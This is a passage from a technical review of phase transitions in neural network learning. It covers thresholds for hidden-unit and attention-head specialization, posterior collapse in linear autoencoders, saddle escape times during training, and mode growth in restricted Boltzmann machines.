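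These results are good evidence that the theory can predict what a network will learn and at what β. The evidence is weaker on whether the transitions are gradual. The criterion detects when the best representation becomes unstable, so it could miss a case in which a distant representation becomes better first. Any hysteresis would also have shifted the observed transitions toward lower β, because each CIFAR10 run started with β near 100 and lowered it to the target value over the first 4,000 steps, approaching every threshold from above.

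Parker and Dimitrov (2022), in *Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcations of the Information Bottleneck and Related Problems*, report only pitchfork bifurcations for this objective and connect the subcritical ones with first-order transitions. Parker and colleagues explain that if the number of available classes exceeds the number of items to be classified by more than one, an earlier convexity result allows only continuous splits. In their own closely related objective, the jumps persist however many classes there are.

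### When a latent variable switches off

A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into a few noisy numbers, its latent variables, and then reconstructs the input from them. Its loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty that keeps the latent variables close to a standard Gaussian. Sometimes the penalty outweighs the improvement in reconstruction, and a latent variable carries no information about the input. This failure is called posterior collapse. When the autoencoder is linear, this too happens at a threshold that can be calculated.

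Consider one latent variable and one principal axis of the data, with variance λ. The encoder multiplies the input by v and adds noise, and the decoder multiplies the result by w. Let σ² be the noise variance that the decoder assumes in the data, and b the weight of the penalty. Near the collapsed state, where v = w = 0, the loss is

L ≈ constant + (w² − 2λvw)/(2σ²) + bλv²/2

The best v for a given w is w/(bσ²). Substituting it leaves

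L ≈ constant + (w²/2σ²)(1 − λ/(bσ²))

The collapsed state is stable when λ < bσ² and unstable when λ > bσ². Solving the full problem gives w² = λ − bσ² above the threshold, so the latent variable becomes active as w grows continuously from zero, as in a supercritical pitchfork. With the standard weight b = 1, the threshold is λ = σ², the same as for the first split of a Gaussian mixture with components of variance σ².

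With several latent variables, each principal axis has its own threshold. If the variances are 10, 4 and 1 and bσ² is 2, two latent variables are active at the optimum. Raising bσ² to 6 leaves only one active. If the network also learns σ², the threshold moves during training. With b = 1 and every latent variable collapsed, the best σ² is the average variance over all directions, which is 5 here. Because this is below the largest variance, complete collapse is unstable, for the same reason that a mixture with a learned width separates without annealing.

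### A dial and a training run

In all these cases, the threshold is a value of a quantity that the researcher sets: a temperature, the weight on prediction or the weight of a penalty. Each point on Wu and Fischer's accuracy curves is the final accuracy of a separate network, so the curves do not show when during training a network learned to recognize a class.

An ordinary training run keeps such settings fixed. If a linear autoencoder starts close to the collapsed state and λ is greater than bσ², the threshold predicts that the latent variable will switch on and which axis of the data it will represent, but not how long the escape from that state will take.

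## Specialization as the amount of training data grows

In clustering, the largest variance in the sample sets the temperature of the first split. When the data have many dimensions but few examples, some directions show a large variance purely by chance, and a model may split along one of them instead of along a real feature. The number of examples then acts as a control parameter, and the model begins to find the feature only above a critical number.

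### Too few points to find a direction

Barkai and Sompolinsky (1994), in *Statistical mechanics of the maximum-likelihood density estimation*, studied this effect in Gaussian mixtures. They fitted P points in N dimensions and let both numbers grow while keeping the sample complexity, α = P/N, fixed. Below a critical α, the centres that best fit the sample have zero overlap with the structure of the true mixture, meaning that they point in directions unrelated to its groups.

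The first split in annealed clustering shows how this can happen. Suppose the data are pure noise with variance 1 in every direction. The largest variance in the sample, λ_max, is then near (1 + 1/√α)² by a standard result on random matrices, which gives 4 at α = 1 and 2.25 at α = 4. Suppose instead that two real groups add variance ν along one direction. The main axis of the sample starts to align with that direction only when αν² > 1, which requires α > 4 for ν = 0.5. With fewer points, two merged centres still split at T = 2λ_max, as the formula predicts, but they split along a direction produced by noise.

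Finding the best fit is also difficult because the likelihood has many local optima. Barkai and Sompolinsky estimated the centres numerically while slowly reducing the assumed width of the Gaussians, a form of annealing. The results agreed well with their theory.

### Teachers and students

Calculations like this are possible because the researcher chooses the true structure. For networks, researchers usually use the teacher-student method, in which a *teacher* network with fixed weights labels random inputs and a *student* network, often with the same architecture, learns from the labelled examples. The researcher can then determine how closely the student resembles the teacher at each α.

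The method replaces thousands of weights with a few order parameters called overlaps, which are the cosines of the angles between the student's weight vectors and the teacher's. When the inputs are random and have many dimensions, the student's error on new examples depends only on the overlaps. The entropy is the logarithm of the number of possible students with given overlaps, and it can also be calculated. A student that matches the teacher closely has a low error, but few such students exist. As the data increase, the error counts for more relative to the entropy, and the most probable overlaps change. Calculating these overlaps for each amount of data gives a complete learning curve without training any networks.

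Most of these calculations include a training temperature, which sets the amount of noise in training. In this section β is the inverse of that temperature, not the precision of a mixture component. At β = ∞ there is no noise and the student minimizes its training error.

### Two hidden units, and more than two

A soft committee machine is a network with K hidden units whose outputs are added with equal, fixed weights:

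output = (1/√K) Σₖ g(wₖ·x/√N)

In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998) gave the teacher and the student K units each, with an S-shaped (sigmoidal) activation function g. Their three order parameters are R, the overlap of a student unit with its own teacher unit; S, its overlap with each of the other teacher units; and C, the overlap between two student units. They measured specialization by Δ = R − S, which is zero in the symmetric state, where every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally. The student is identical to the teacher when R = 1 and S = C = 0.

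They worked in the limit of high training temperature, where noise swamps all but very large datasets. The quantity that matters is then α = βP/(NK), the number of examples per weight multiplied by β. The student's state minimizes a free energy:

f = αKε − s

Here ε is the error on new examples and s is the entropy. With few data the entropy dominates and the units stay alike.

With two hidden units, exchanging the student's units turns Δ into −Δ, which again rules out odd powers of Δ. The transition is second-order, and Δ grows as the square root of the distance above the threshold. With three or more units, this symmetry is gone, and Biehl and colleagues found a first-order transition.

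Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis and compared sigmoidal units with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The table gives the values of α at which each network's state changes.

| Activation | Hidden units K | Specialized state appears | Specialized state becomes the best | Symmetric state loses stability |
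|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidal | 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Sigmoidal | 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Sigmoidal | very many | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |
| ReLU | 2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| ReLU | 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| ReLU | very many | 2π | 2π | 2π |

The thresholds can be compared within each row but not between the two activation functions, because rescaling the function rescales α. With 100 sigmoidal units, the symmetric state remains stable until α ≈ 1,257, about 18 times the value at which the specialized state becomes better. A student that starts with all its units alike may therefore fail to specialize even with more than enough data.

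Passing the last threshold may not help either. Oostwal and colleagues found a state that the 1998 analysis had missed. When the symmetric state of a sigmoidal network with three or more units loses stability, a state with R < S replaces it, in which each student unit resembles its own teacher unit less than it resembles the other teacher units. This state generalizes poorly and remains stable however much data the student receives.

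Both groups checked their results by simulating small networks with 50 inputs. Oostwal and colleagues started each run with a slight bias toward one of the competing states, so their simulations confirm that both states exist but don't show which one ordinary training would reach.

### Why the activation function matters

The difference between the two activation functions comes down to one term in the free energy. When K is very large, the sum of the student's weight vectors matches the sum of the teacher's before any unit specializes. That leaves Δ as the only free quantity. Expanding the published formulas for small Δ gives the free energy per hidden unit:

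Sigmoidal: f/K ≈ constant + Δ²/2 − αΔ³/(24π)

ReLU: f/K ≈ constant + (1/2 − α/(4π))Δ² + (1/4 − α/(48π))Δ⁴

The term Δ²/2 is the entropy lost by specializing, and the terms with α are the benefit of a lower error. For ReLU, the coefficient of Δ² becomes negative at α = 2π. The coefficient of Δ⁴ is positive at that point (5/24), so the bifurcation is a supercritical pitchfork.

For sigmoidal units, the lowest-order term in the benefit is Δ³. Near Δ = 0, the benefit is therefore smaller than the penalty for every α, and the symmetric state remains a local minimum. The specialized state becomes better than the symmetric state at α ≈ 69.1, where Δ is about 0.75 according to the full formula. Ziyin and Ueda's networks with two or more hidden layers have a first-order transition for the same reason.

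The two powers come from the nonlinear parts of the activation functions. ReLU can be written as x/2 + |x|/2. A sum of linear functions depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, so identical units can learn the linear part together. To learn the rest, |x|/2, the units must specialize. Because |x|/2 is an even function, its contribution to the match between student and teacher begins with the square of the overlap. The sigmoidal function is odd, so the next contribution after its linear part is proportional to the cube of the overlap.

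The ReLU formula has only even powers of Δ, so when K is very large, a negative Δ is as good as a positive one, even though it means that each student unit points away from its teacher unit. This works because max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x). The reversed unit supplies max(0, −x), and the other units together supply x. The theory therefore predicts the axis along which a unit will specialize, but two different arrangements of weights do almost equally well. With a finite number of units, only the arrangement with R > S can match the teacher perfectly.

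The ReLU transition is strictly continuous only for K = 2 units and as K goes to infinity, although Oostwal and colleagues describe it as continuous for every K. For other K, a small cubic term remains in their formula. With ten units, this term implies a jump in Δ of about 0.03, which is too small to notice in their learning curves.

### The threshold without training noise

A high training temperature makes the mathematics easy but is unlike practical training, in which the student tries to fit its examples closely. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, calculated the transition at any temperature for a large number of ReLU units. They define α as P/(NK), the number of examples per weight, without the factor β. The units begin to specialize when

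αβ̃ = 2π, with β̃ = β / (1 + β(1/4 − 1/(2π)))

The constant in brackets is about 0.0908. Solving for α gives

α_c = 2π/β + 2π × 0.0908 ≈ 2π/β + 0.571

At β = 1 the threshold is about 6.85, and at β = 5 it is about 1.83. As the temperature falls to zero, the first term vanishes and α_c approaches (π − 2)/2, or about 0.57. At high temperature the second term becomes negligible and αβ = 2π, which agrees with Oostwal and colleagues.

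A value of 0.57 means that specialization begins at 57 examples per 100 weights. Many different students can fit so few examples perfectly, and according to the calculation, a typical one of these has already begun to specialize.

The constant 0.0908 is also the student's error in the symmetric state. It adds to the temperature 1/β in the formula for α_c, so the part of the teacher's output that identical units cannot reproduce raises the threshold just as training noise would.

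The result depends on the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. The method averages over all possible datasets by taking n copies of the student trained on the same data and letting n go to zero. Afanah and Rosenow assume replica symmetry, meaning that any two copies overlap to the same degree. This assumption would be wrong if the good students formed many separate clusters, and Afanah and Rosenow did not test whether their solution is stable against such clustering. The high-temperature results do not depend on the assumption, and the two calculations agree where both apply.

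### Attention heads that learn different features

Catteau and colleagues applied the method to attention. In their model, each input is a sequence of L tokens, and each token is a vector of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also carries a signal made up of hidden features. The network has to return that token, so it must learn what the signal looks like.

Each head h has a single learned vector kₕ and scores every token by its overlap with kₕ. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the same formula that soft clustering applies to distances. The head outputs the weighted average of the tokens, and the network averages the outputs of its heads. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights. The control parameter α is the number of training sequences divided by D.

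The first version of the task uses two heads and two features. One feature has strength ν₁ and the same sign in every sequence. The other has strength ν₂ and is positive in half the sequences and negative in the rest. A head aligned with the positive sign of this second feature gives the signal token a low score whenever the sign is negative, so two identical heads gain nothing from the feature. If the heads point in opposite directions along it, each can detect one sign.

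When λ is large enough, the heads stay identical and learn only the constant feature until α reaches a critical value. Above that value, they specialize, and their overlaps with the flipping feature are equal and opposite. The phase transition is second-order, and the test error has a kink at the same α.

When λ is small, a third phase comes between these two. The heads differ, but only in directions unrelated to either feature. Each head fits different noise in the training sample, while both still have the same overlap with the constant feature and none with the flipping one. Where this phase gives the lowest training loss, it delays specialization, so weaker regularization can mean that the network needs more data to specialize. The distance between two heads is therefore a poor order parameter for specialization. If two heads attend to different tokens, a researcher still has to check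 whether the difference reflects a feature of the data or only noise.

The threshold comes from a stability calculation. Catteau and colleagues solve their equations for the order parameters by iteration. They add a small overlap with the unlearned feature and calculate the matrix that multiplies this overlap in each iteration. Specialization begins when the matrix's largest eigenvalue reaches 1. The factor βλ has the same role in clustering, but it follows directly from the data, whereas this matrix depends on the symmetric solution at the same α, which has to be found numerically.

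### From strong features to weak ones

In the second version of the task, every feature varies at random around zero, and ν is its variance. Identical heads then cannot easily learn any feature. With little data, the network learns nothing useful, and its test error rises as data is added because it fits noise. At a first critical α, the heads align with the strongest feature, at a second with the next strongest, and so on. Each transition is second-order. If two features are equally strong, their thresholds coincide.

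This is a cascade like the one in clustering, with increasing data in place of falling temperature. A network trained on less data should therefore learn only the stronger features. Here the preference for simple patterns is already present in the best solution for each amount of data, whatever method finds it, although researchers often attribute such a preference to the way gradient descent moves through the loss.

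Catteau and colleagues also calculated the best possible performance of a method that knows how the data were generated. Such a method can detect a feature only when αν² > 1, the same condition as for the main axis of a sample. This means α must exceed 0.04 for a feature of strength 5 and 0.0625 for one of strength 4. The attention network needs more data than this for each feature, so its thresholds depend on the architecture and the training objective as well as on the information in the data.

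The researchers compared these predictions with networks trained by gradient-based optimization, using tokens of 2,000 to 6,000 dimensions and ten random starts for each setting. Before training, they removed any chance alignment between the initial weights and the hidden features so that it could not help the networks find those features. The trained networks' errors and overlaps matched those predicted for the global minimum. This agreement supports the calculation, which assumes replica symmetry, a property nobody has proved for this kind of loss. It also shows that the theory's assumption of infinite dimension is a good approximation at these sizes. But the training data came from the same artificial model as the theory, so the comparison cannot show that real data behave this way.

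In a further experiment outside the solvable model, Catteau and colleagues trained transformers to convergence on datasets of different sizes. The task was to predict the next token of an artificial sequence in which the prediction depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. With more data, the networks used more of the groups, starting with the most informative. This supports the predicted order of learning, although the theory gives no thresholds for this task.

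### A head that learns to copy

Some attention heads develop abruptly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single head that has to copy the previous token at each position, which is the first step in an induction head. They calculated the Bayesian posterior over attention patterns for P training sequences and reduced it to two order parameters, one measuring uniform attention to the whole sequence and the other measuring copying. Here P is the number of sequences, not divided by a dimension.

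They compared softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights. With linear attention, reversing the sign of every attention weight does not change the posterior, because the output weights can be reversed to compensate. As P grows, the head first goes through a second-order transition from ignoring the sequence to attending to all of it equally. Copying then develops smoothly, without another transition, because the sign symmetry is already broken.

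With softmax, the attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so the sign symmetry is gone and the head attends uniformly from the start. In the main example, the most probable pattern jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying at P ≈ 300. The jump occurs because the posterior combines a penalty on copying that rises steeply at first and then only logarithmically with a benefit that is small for a weak copying pattern and much larger for a strong one. A weak copying pattern is therefore less probable than either none or a strong one. For long sequences of length L, the critical P grows roughly as L(ln L)².

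The symmetry of the tasks may explain why the copying task produces a jump while the heads in Catteau and colleagues' model separate continuously. Softmax alone cannot be the reason, since both models use it. In Catteau and colleagues' task, a flipping feature is positive as often as it is negative, so reversing the heads' overlaps with it changes nothing and only even powers of the overlaps can appear. This allows a continuous transition but does not guarantee one. In the copying task, attending more to the previous token is not equivalent to attending less to it, so odd powers can appear and a jump becomes possible. The specialization itself also differs, because a single head learns to copy, whereas Catteau and colleagues' interchangeable heads come to differ from one another.

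Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no advance signal, which makes the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This applies to someone who only monitors the network. Their formula predicts the critical P from sequence length, the number of different tokens and regularization strength. They could derive it because they knew the task and had only one head to analyse.

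### The best solution and the one that training finds

All these thresholds describe the best or most probable network for a given amount of data. Training may not reach that network, and the evidence on whether it does varies with the type of transition. In a second-order transition, the symmetric state becomes unstable at the same point where the specialized state becomes better, so nothing keeps the units alike beyond that point. The simulations by Catteau and colleagues are consistent with this.

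In a first-order transition, training could remain in the old state long after a better one exists. Sigmoidal committee machines are the extreme case. But when Lavie and colleagues trained networks on the copying task with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, every softmax run on both sides of the jump reached the predicted global minimum. Each run started from random weights and used a fixed amount of data. A network that had already settled into uniform attention before its dataset grew might behave differently. Some runs with linear attention did end in worse local minima, and the published comparison leaves them out.

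The solvable models assume that the researcher knows the features, and this is the hardest assumption to carry over to real networks. In these models, the researcher plants the features and sets their strengths, and in the committee machines the student also has exactly as many units as the teacher. In a language model, nobody knows the strength ν of a grammatical relation in advance. Catteau and colleagues found that heads tracking grammar appear over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes in BERT, a small language model, but they had to find that range by experiment.

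In practice, researchers also usually train one network for a growing number of steps, rather than a separate network on each dataset. Catteau and colleagues show that, in the limit of strong regularization, the same curvature of the loss determines both the data threshold and the time a network takes to leave the symmetric state.

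## Specialization over training time in solvable models

A network that starts near a saddle can stay on a plateau for a long time before its loss drops, even though no control parameter changes. In solvable models, researchers can calculate how long the network takes to escape and what it learns as it escapes.

### The escape time

Close to a saddle, the slope of the loss is proportional to the distance from it. Let ε be the network's displacement along the direction in which the loss curves downward, and let C be the size of that curvature. Gradient descent then gives

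dε/dt = Cε, so ε(t) = ε₀ exp(Ct)

where ε₀ is the displacement at the start and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. If the change becomes visible at a displacement ε*, the escape time is

t = (1/C) ln(ε*/ε₀)

With C = 0.4 and ε* = 0.5, a network that starts at ε₀ = 0.01 escapes after about 9.8 time units, and one that starts at 0.001 escapes after about 15.5. Each further tenfold reduction in ε₀ adds about 5.8 time units.

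Most of this growth is hard to see in the loss, which falls in proportion to ε². In the second case, the displacement reaches 0.05 after 9.8 units, but the loss has then fallen by only 1 percent of the amount it will have fallen by 15.5 units. The plateau and the drop are parts of the same exponential curve, and nothing special happens when the drop begins.

Forecasting when specialization will occur requires C and ε₀. A 10 percent error in C shifts the predicted time by about 10 percent. A factor-of-two error in ε₀, which is usually harder to know, shifts it by only 1.7 units in this example.

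The starting point also affects what the network learns. Suppose that a second direction has a growth rate of 0.3 but starts at 0.005, five times further out than the first. It reaches 0.5 after 15.4 units of time, slightly before the faster-growing first direction. If both start a thousand times closer to the saddle, the first direction reaches 0.5 after 32.8 units and the second after 38.4. Small initial weights therefore delay specialization but make its direction easier to predict from the Hessian.

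### Identical hidden units in online learning

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla worked out how specialization develops during training in a soft committee machine with sigmoidal units. The student network is trained on each example once, so the number of examples divided by the input dimension serves as time. When the input dimension is very large, the overlaps between the units' weight vectors obey a closed set of differential equations.

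With three hidden units in each network, the student quickly learns as much as three identical units can. Every student unit then has the same overlap with every teacher unit, about 0.26, and for small learning rates the theory predicts a plateau at an error of 0.0203. This state is unstable to one kind of change, in which each student unit gains overlap with one teacher unit and loses the same total amount with the others. The change does not affect the error to first order, so it is not visible in the loss curve at first.

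With K hidden units and a learning rate η, the imbalance grows by a factor of e in a time

τ/η, with τ = (π/2K)(2K − 1)^(1/2) (2K + 1)^(3/2)

For K = 3, τ is about 21.7. At η = 0.1, the network therefore needs about 217 examples per input dimension for every factor of e. For large K, τ approaches 2πK, so wider networks stay on the plateau longer.

Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps from between 0 and 10⁻¹². An imbalance takes roughly 5,500 examples per input dimension to grow from 10⁻¹² to 0.1. In an actual network with N inputs, random initial overlaps are of order 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. Growth from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 500 examples per input dimension. Much of the plateau's length in their curves therefore comes from the choice of starting point.

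A higher learning rate shortens the plateau, but above roughly √3π/K, or 1.8 for three units, the fully specialized solution becomes unstable. The learning rate is therefore a control parameter in the strict sense. The 1997 review *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* mentions other fixed points of online learning that split in two as the learning rate increases, which usually means that a symmetry has broken.

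The delay also depends on the training algorithm. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* (2002), Inoue, Park and Okada found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's units resemble one another. Natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the network's output, had no plateau in the limit of a low learning rate, however similar the units were. A forecast based only on the loss surface would miss this difference.

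These plateaus correspond to the transitions that occur as a dataset grows, and Biehl and colleagues attribute both to the symmetry between hidden units. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft–Committee Machines* (Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, 1998) calculates the equilibrium states of a very wide student, which specializes through a first-order transition at a critical dataset size. In the paper's simulations, stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set went through plateaus that the equilibrium theory described quantitatively.

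### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers and no nonlinear function between them. It can represent only linear functions, but *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) points out, in a survey of explanations for plateaus, that its training is highly nonlinear. This is because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli gave the classical solution in 2014.

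The correlation between inputs and outputs can be broken down into singular modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the initial weights are small and suitably aligned, a two-layer network learns each mode independently of the rest.

For a single mode, let u and v be the weights in the two layers, so that the network reproduces the mode with strength a = uv. The loss is (s − uv)²/2, which gives du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv). If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and

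da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The point a = 0 is a saddle, and a grows away from it exponentially at rate 2s, where s is the mode's strength. Starting from a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 is half learned after 1.3 time units and a mode of strength 1 after 3.5. The stronger mode goes from 10 to 90 percent learned in 0.7 units, so it is nearly finished before the weaker one becomes noticeable. The loss therefore falls in steps, one for each mode.

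Modes in a deep linear network emerge from strongest to weakest, as splits do in annealed clustering. In annealing, the weaker splits occur only at lower temperatures, whereas all of the network's modes grow from the start of training and the weaker ones take longer.

### Saddles without curvature

The escape time contains a logarithm only if C is greater than zero. If the loss is flat to second order and the first downward term is cubic, the growth rate shrinks along with the displacement. With dε/dt = 0.4ε², a network that starts at 0.01 takes 245 time units to reach 0.5, and one that starts ten times closer, at 0.001, takes 2,495, about ten times as long.

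Something similar happens in wide networks. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, let the number of hidden units k grow in proportion to the input dimension, whereas Saad and Solla's equations assume a fixed number of units. Their student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function collectively, without any of its units coming to resemble a particular teacher unit. Specialization depends on the next term in the expansion of the activation function. If that term has degree r, which is at least 3, the number of training steps before specialization scales as

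k^r / (log k)^(r − 2)

For r = 3, doubling the width makes the time before specialization nearly eight times as long. Once the student has learned the quadratic part, its gradients fluctuate less, which speeds up specialization, but only by a constant factor.

The length of a plateau could therefore grow with the logarithm of the network's size or with a power of it, depending on the lowest-order term in the loss that distinguishes the units.

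### Attention heads leave the saddle

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to attention. It introduced a model in which several heads must find the one token in a sequence that carries a signal. Catteau and colleagues later studied this model with fixed datasets, but Sagitova and colleagues used new sequences at every training step, so the network could not memorize the noise in a fixed sample.

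As the token dimension D goes to infinity, a few order parameters describe the whole course of training. The main ones are the overlaps between each head and each hidden feature. They follow gradient descent on a loss that depends only on the order parameters, with time equal to the learning rate times the number of steps. Simulations with D = 10,000 agreed closely with these equations.

When the signal combines a constant feature with a flipping one, its mean points along the constant feature. At the start of training, the loss decreases in the direction of that mean equally for every head, so the heads align with it together. This alignment takes a time that does not grow with D and uses somewhat more than order D sequences.

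To use the flipping feature, the heads have to separate, which they can do only because of small differences left by initialization or by the randomness of the training examples. A random vector in D dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√D with any given direction. If s₀ is the scale of the initial weights, then ε₀ is about s₀/√D, and the escape time becomes

t ≈ (1/C) ln(ε*√D/s₀)

This grows as log D, and the number of sequences needed grows as D log D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, two heads and two features of strength 2, the heads began to align with the constant feature around time 1 and specialized around time 10. The proof assumes a small mean signal and small initial weights, but the two stages also appeared in simulations with larger values.

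The exact moment of specialization differed from run to run. To match the equations to a particular simulation, Sagitova and colleagues had to supply that run's initial overlaps. They could measure these overlaps because they had planted the features.

They conjecture that the uncertainty disappears as D grows if the specialization time is divided by ln(√D/s₀). This rescaled time should approach 1/C in every run, because the random part of ε₀ adds only a constant to an ever larger logarithm. They tested this with 100 runs at each setting. As the initial weights became smaller, the average rescaled times at different D converged on the same value and the variance fell. The variance approached zero only when D also became large, since at finite D the curvature varies slightly between datasets.

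Rescaling time makes the predicted time of specialization look more certain than it is. For two heads, the initial difference along the flipping feature is roughly Gaussian, and the logarithm of its size has a standard deviation of about 1.1 at any D. A forecast made without the initial overlaps is therefore uncertain by about 1.1/C in unscaled time. When D = 10,000 and s₀ = 1, this uncertainty is about a quarter of ln(√D/s₀)/C. Making the initial weights a thousand times smaller reduces that fraction to about a tenth, mostly because the wait for specialization is longer.

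### Which head learns what

When every feature has mean zero, the loss at the saddle curves most sharply along the feature with the largest variance. The heads therefore learn the features from strongest to weakest during training, the same order in which they learn them as the dataset grows.

Early in specialization, the heads tend to divide evenly along the strongest feature. Each half then divides along the next strongest. With four heads and features of strength 8 and 2, two heads take each sign of the stronger feature, and each pair then separates along the weaker one, so every head ends up with a different combination of signs. Larger sets of heads can divide unevenly at first because of their random initial weights, but some heads then switch sign and restore the balance.

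Each head therefore learns a mixture of features. With what Sagitova and colleagues call Bayes-softmax, which normalizes the scores across all the heads together, each head tends to learn one feature instead, although the same directions in feature space become unstable first. The Hessian at the saddle predicts which features the network will learn and in what order, but here it doesn't determine how the heads divide them.

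Sagitova and colleagues also tried a task with real images. One patch in each sequence contained a noisy handwritten digit, and the rest contained only noise. They treated each digit's average image as a feature and trained ten heads. As the initial weights became smaller, the rescaled specialization time for each digit converged to its own value, which was the same from run to run. This supports the escape mechanism for data with non-Gaussian features, though the task still has an obvious signal.

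### One curvature for data and for time

Catteau and colleagues determine whether the data threshold for specialization is related to when specialization occurs in training. They do this for the first specialization in the version of the task where every feature varies around zero. In this version, the network has no mean signal to learn first, and the saddle is the state in which all the weights are zero.

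For online training without regularization, the escape time is ln(√D/s₀)/C plus terms that become negligible in comparison as D goes to infinity and then s₀ goes to zero. Here C is the largest downward curvature, along the strongest feature, of the average loss on new data.

For training on a fixed dataset, they consider strong regularization. The penalty λ and the sample complexity α both become large while their ratio stays fixed, so the network does not fit noise. Near zero, the training objective for an overlap m is then

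constant + (λ − αC)m²/2

The data favour the feature with a strength of αC, and the penalty opposes it with a strength of λ. The symmetric state loses stability when the two are equal, at α_c = λ/C. Putting the results together gives

t / ln(√D/s₀) = α_c/λ = 1/C

A single number, calculable before training, gives both the critical amount of data and the specialization time. This is the clearest link yet between a static bifurcation and when specialization occurs during training.

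The Hessian that Sagitova and colleagues derived makes C explicit. For softmax attention with H heads, sequences of L tokens and a feature of strength ν, and in the units that Catteau and colleagues use, it gives

C = ν(L − 1)(L − 2)/(HL³)

Specialization happens sooner when the feature is stronger and later when there are more heads. Longer sequences also delay it once they exceed about five tokens. Catteau and colleagues tested the correspondence with one feature of strength 8, two heads and sequences of five tokens, for which C = 0.384 and 1/C is about 2.6. With their penalty of λ = 3, the predicted threshold is 7.8 sequences per dimension. With D = 5,000 and s₀ = 0.001, the predicted specialization time is about 29. Ten online runs and five sets of fixed-data solutions all specialized close to the predicted 1/C on their respective rescaled axes.

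The two events still differ in kind. With a fixed dataset below the threshold, the symmetric state is stable, so more training steps will not make the heads specialize. In online training, the same state is unstable from the first step, so the heads will eventually specialize. The equality holds only for the first feature and in the limits described. With weaker regularization or ordinary stochastic gradient descent, Catteau and colleagues expect the two rescaled values to differ but the mechanism to remain the same.

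### When the curvature itself changes

The escape-time formula treats C as constant, but in a deep network C can change sign as the surrounding layers learn. The growth rates then add up over time:

ln(ε(t)/ε₀) = ∫ C dt

While C is negative, the displacement shrinks, and the network has to make up for this later.

The pitchfork equation dx/dt = μx − x³ illustrates the delay. If μ rises from −0.5 by 0.01 per unit of time and x starts at 0.1, x shrinks to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ by the time μ reaches zero. The state at zero is then unstable, but x does not return to 0.1 until μ is about +0.5, which is 50 time units later. This is called a delayed bifurcation, or slow passage. If μ rises at a tenth of the speed, x still returns to 0.1 at μ ≈ 0.5, so the departure is no closer to the true threshold. The delay is now 500 time units, because the system has spent longer in the stable range.

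Noise shortens the delay because it keeps x from shrinking as far. If a random term σ dW, where W is Brownian motion, is added to each small change in x in the first example, x typically reaches 0.1 at μ ≈ 0.25 for σ = 0.001 and at μ ≈ 0.39 for σ = 0.00001. In training, the random choice of examples adds such noise, so batch size and learning rate can affect when a split becomes visible even if they don't move the critical point.

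Someone tracking the curvature in this example would see it change sign at μ = 0, well before x had moved noticeably. The length of a delay is much less informative. In grokking, for instance, a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training examples, and we cannot tell from the delay alone whether the network was slowly leaving an old saddle or its earlier state had only recently become unstable.

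## Boltzmann machines trained on real data

The solvable networks learned from synthetic data whose features had known strengths. The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), an early generative network that produces new examples resembling its training data, allows a stricter test using real data. In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024) calculated the critical weight size at which an RBM should undergo a transition, then trained RBMs on genomes, handwritten digits and photographs of faces to see whether the transition occurred as predicted.

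### Training as cooling

An RBM has a layer of visible units, one for each pixel or other variable in the data, and a layer of hidden units. Each unit takes one of two values. Weights connect every visible unit to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. A configuration v, h has the energy

E(v, h) = −Σ vᵢWᵢₐhₐ + bias terms

and a probability proportional to exp(−E). To generate an example, one updates the units at random many times according to these probabilities and reads off the visible ones.

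Training increases the probability of the data. Each weight changes at the rate

dWᵢₐ/dt = ⟨vᵢhₐ⟩_data − ⟨vᵢhₐ⟩_model

The first term is the average product of the two units when the visible units are set to training examples. The second is the same average over configurations that the network generates. When the two match, the weight stops changing.

In physics, a configuration with energy E at temperature T has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). An RBM has T = 1, but doubling all its weights and biases has the same effect as halving T. Training enlarges the weights, which has the effect of cooling the model. *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Béreux, Decelle and colleagues, 2024) also compares training to slow cooling, except that each training update changes all the parameters instead of only the temperature.

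### Which directions grow

The weight matrix is a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern u across the visible units with a pattern across the hidden units, and its strength is a singular value w. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2017), in *Spectral Dynamics of Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, worked out how the modes grow in a linear RBM, which also approximates a binary one early in training. The patterns u rotate until they match the principal axes of the data. Along an axis with variance λ, the singular value then follows

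dw/dt = w[λ − σ²/(1 − σ²w²)]

where σ² is the variance of a visible unit without any connections, and the hidden units have variance 1. Near w = 0 the bracket is λ − σ², so a mode grows only if λ > σ². This is also the condition for the first split of a Gaussian mixture and for a linear autoencoder's latent variable to switch on.

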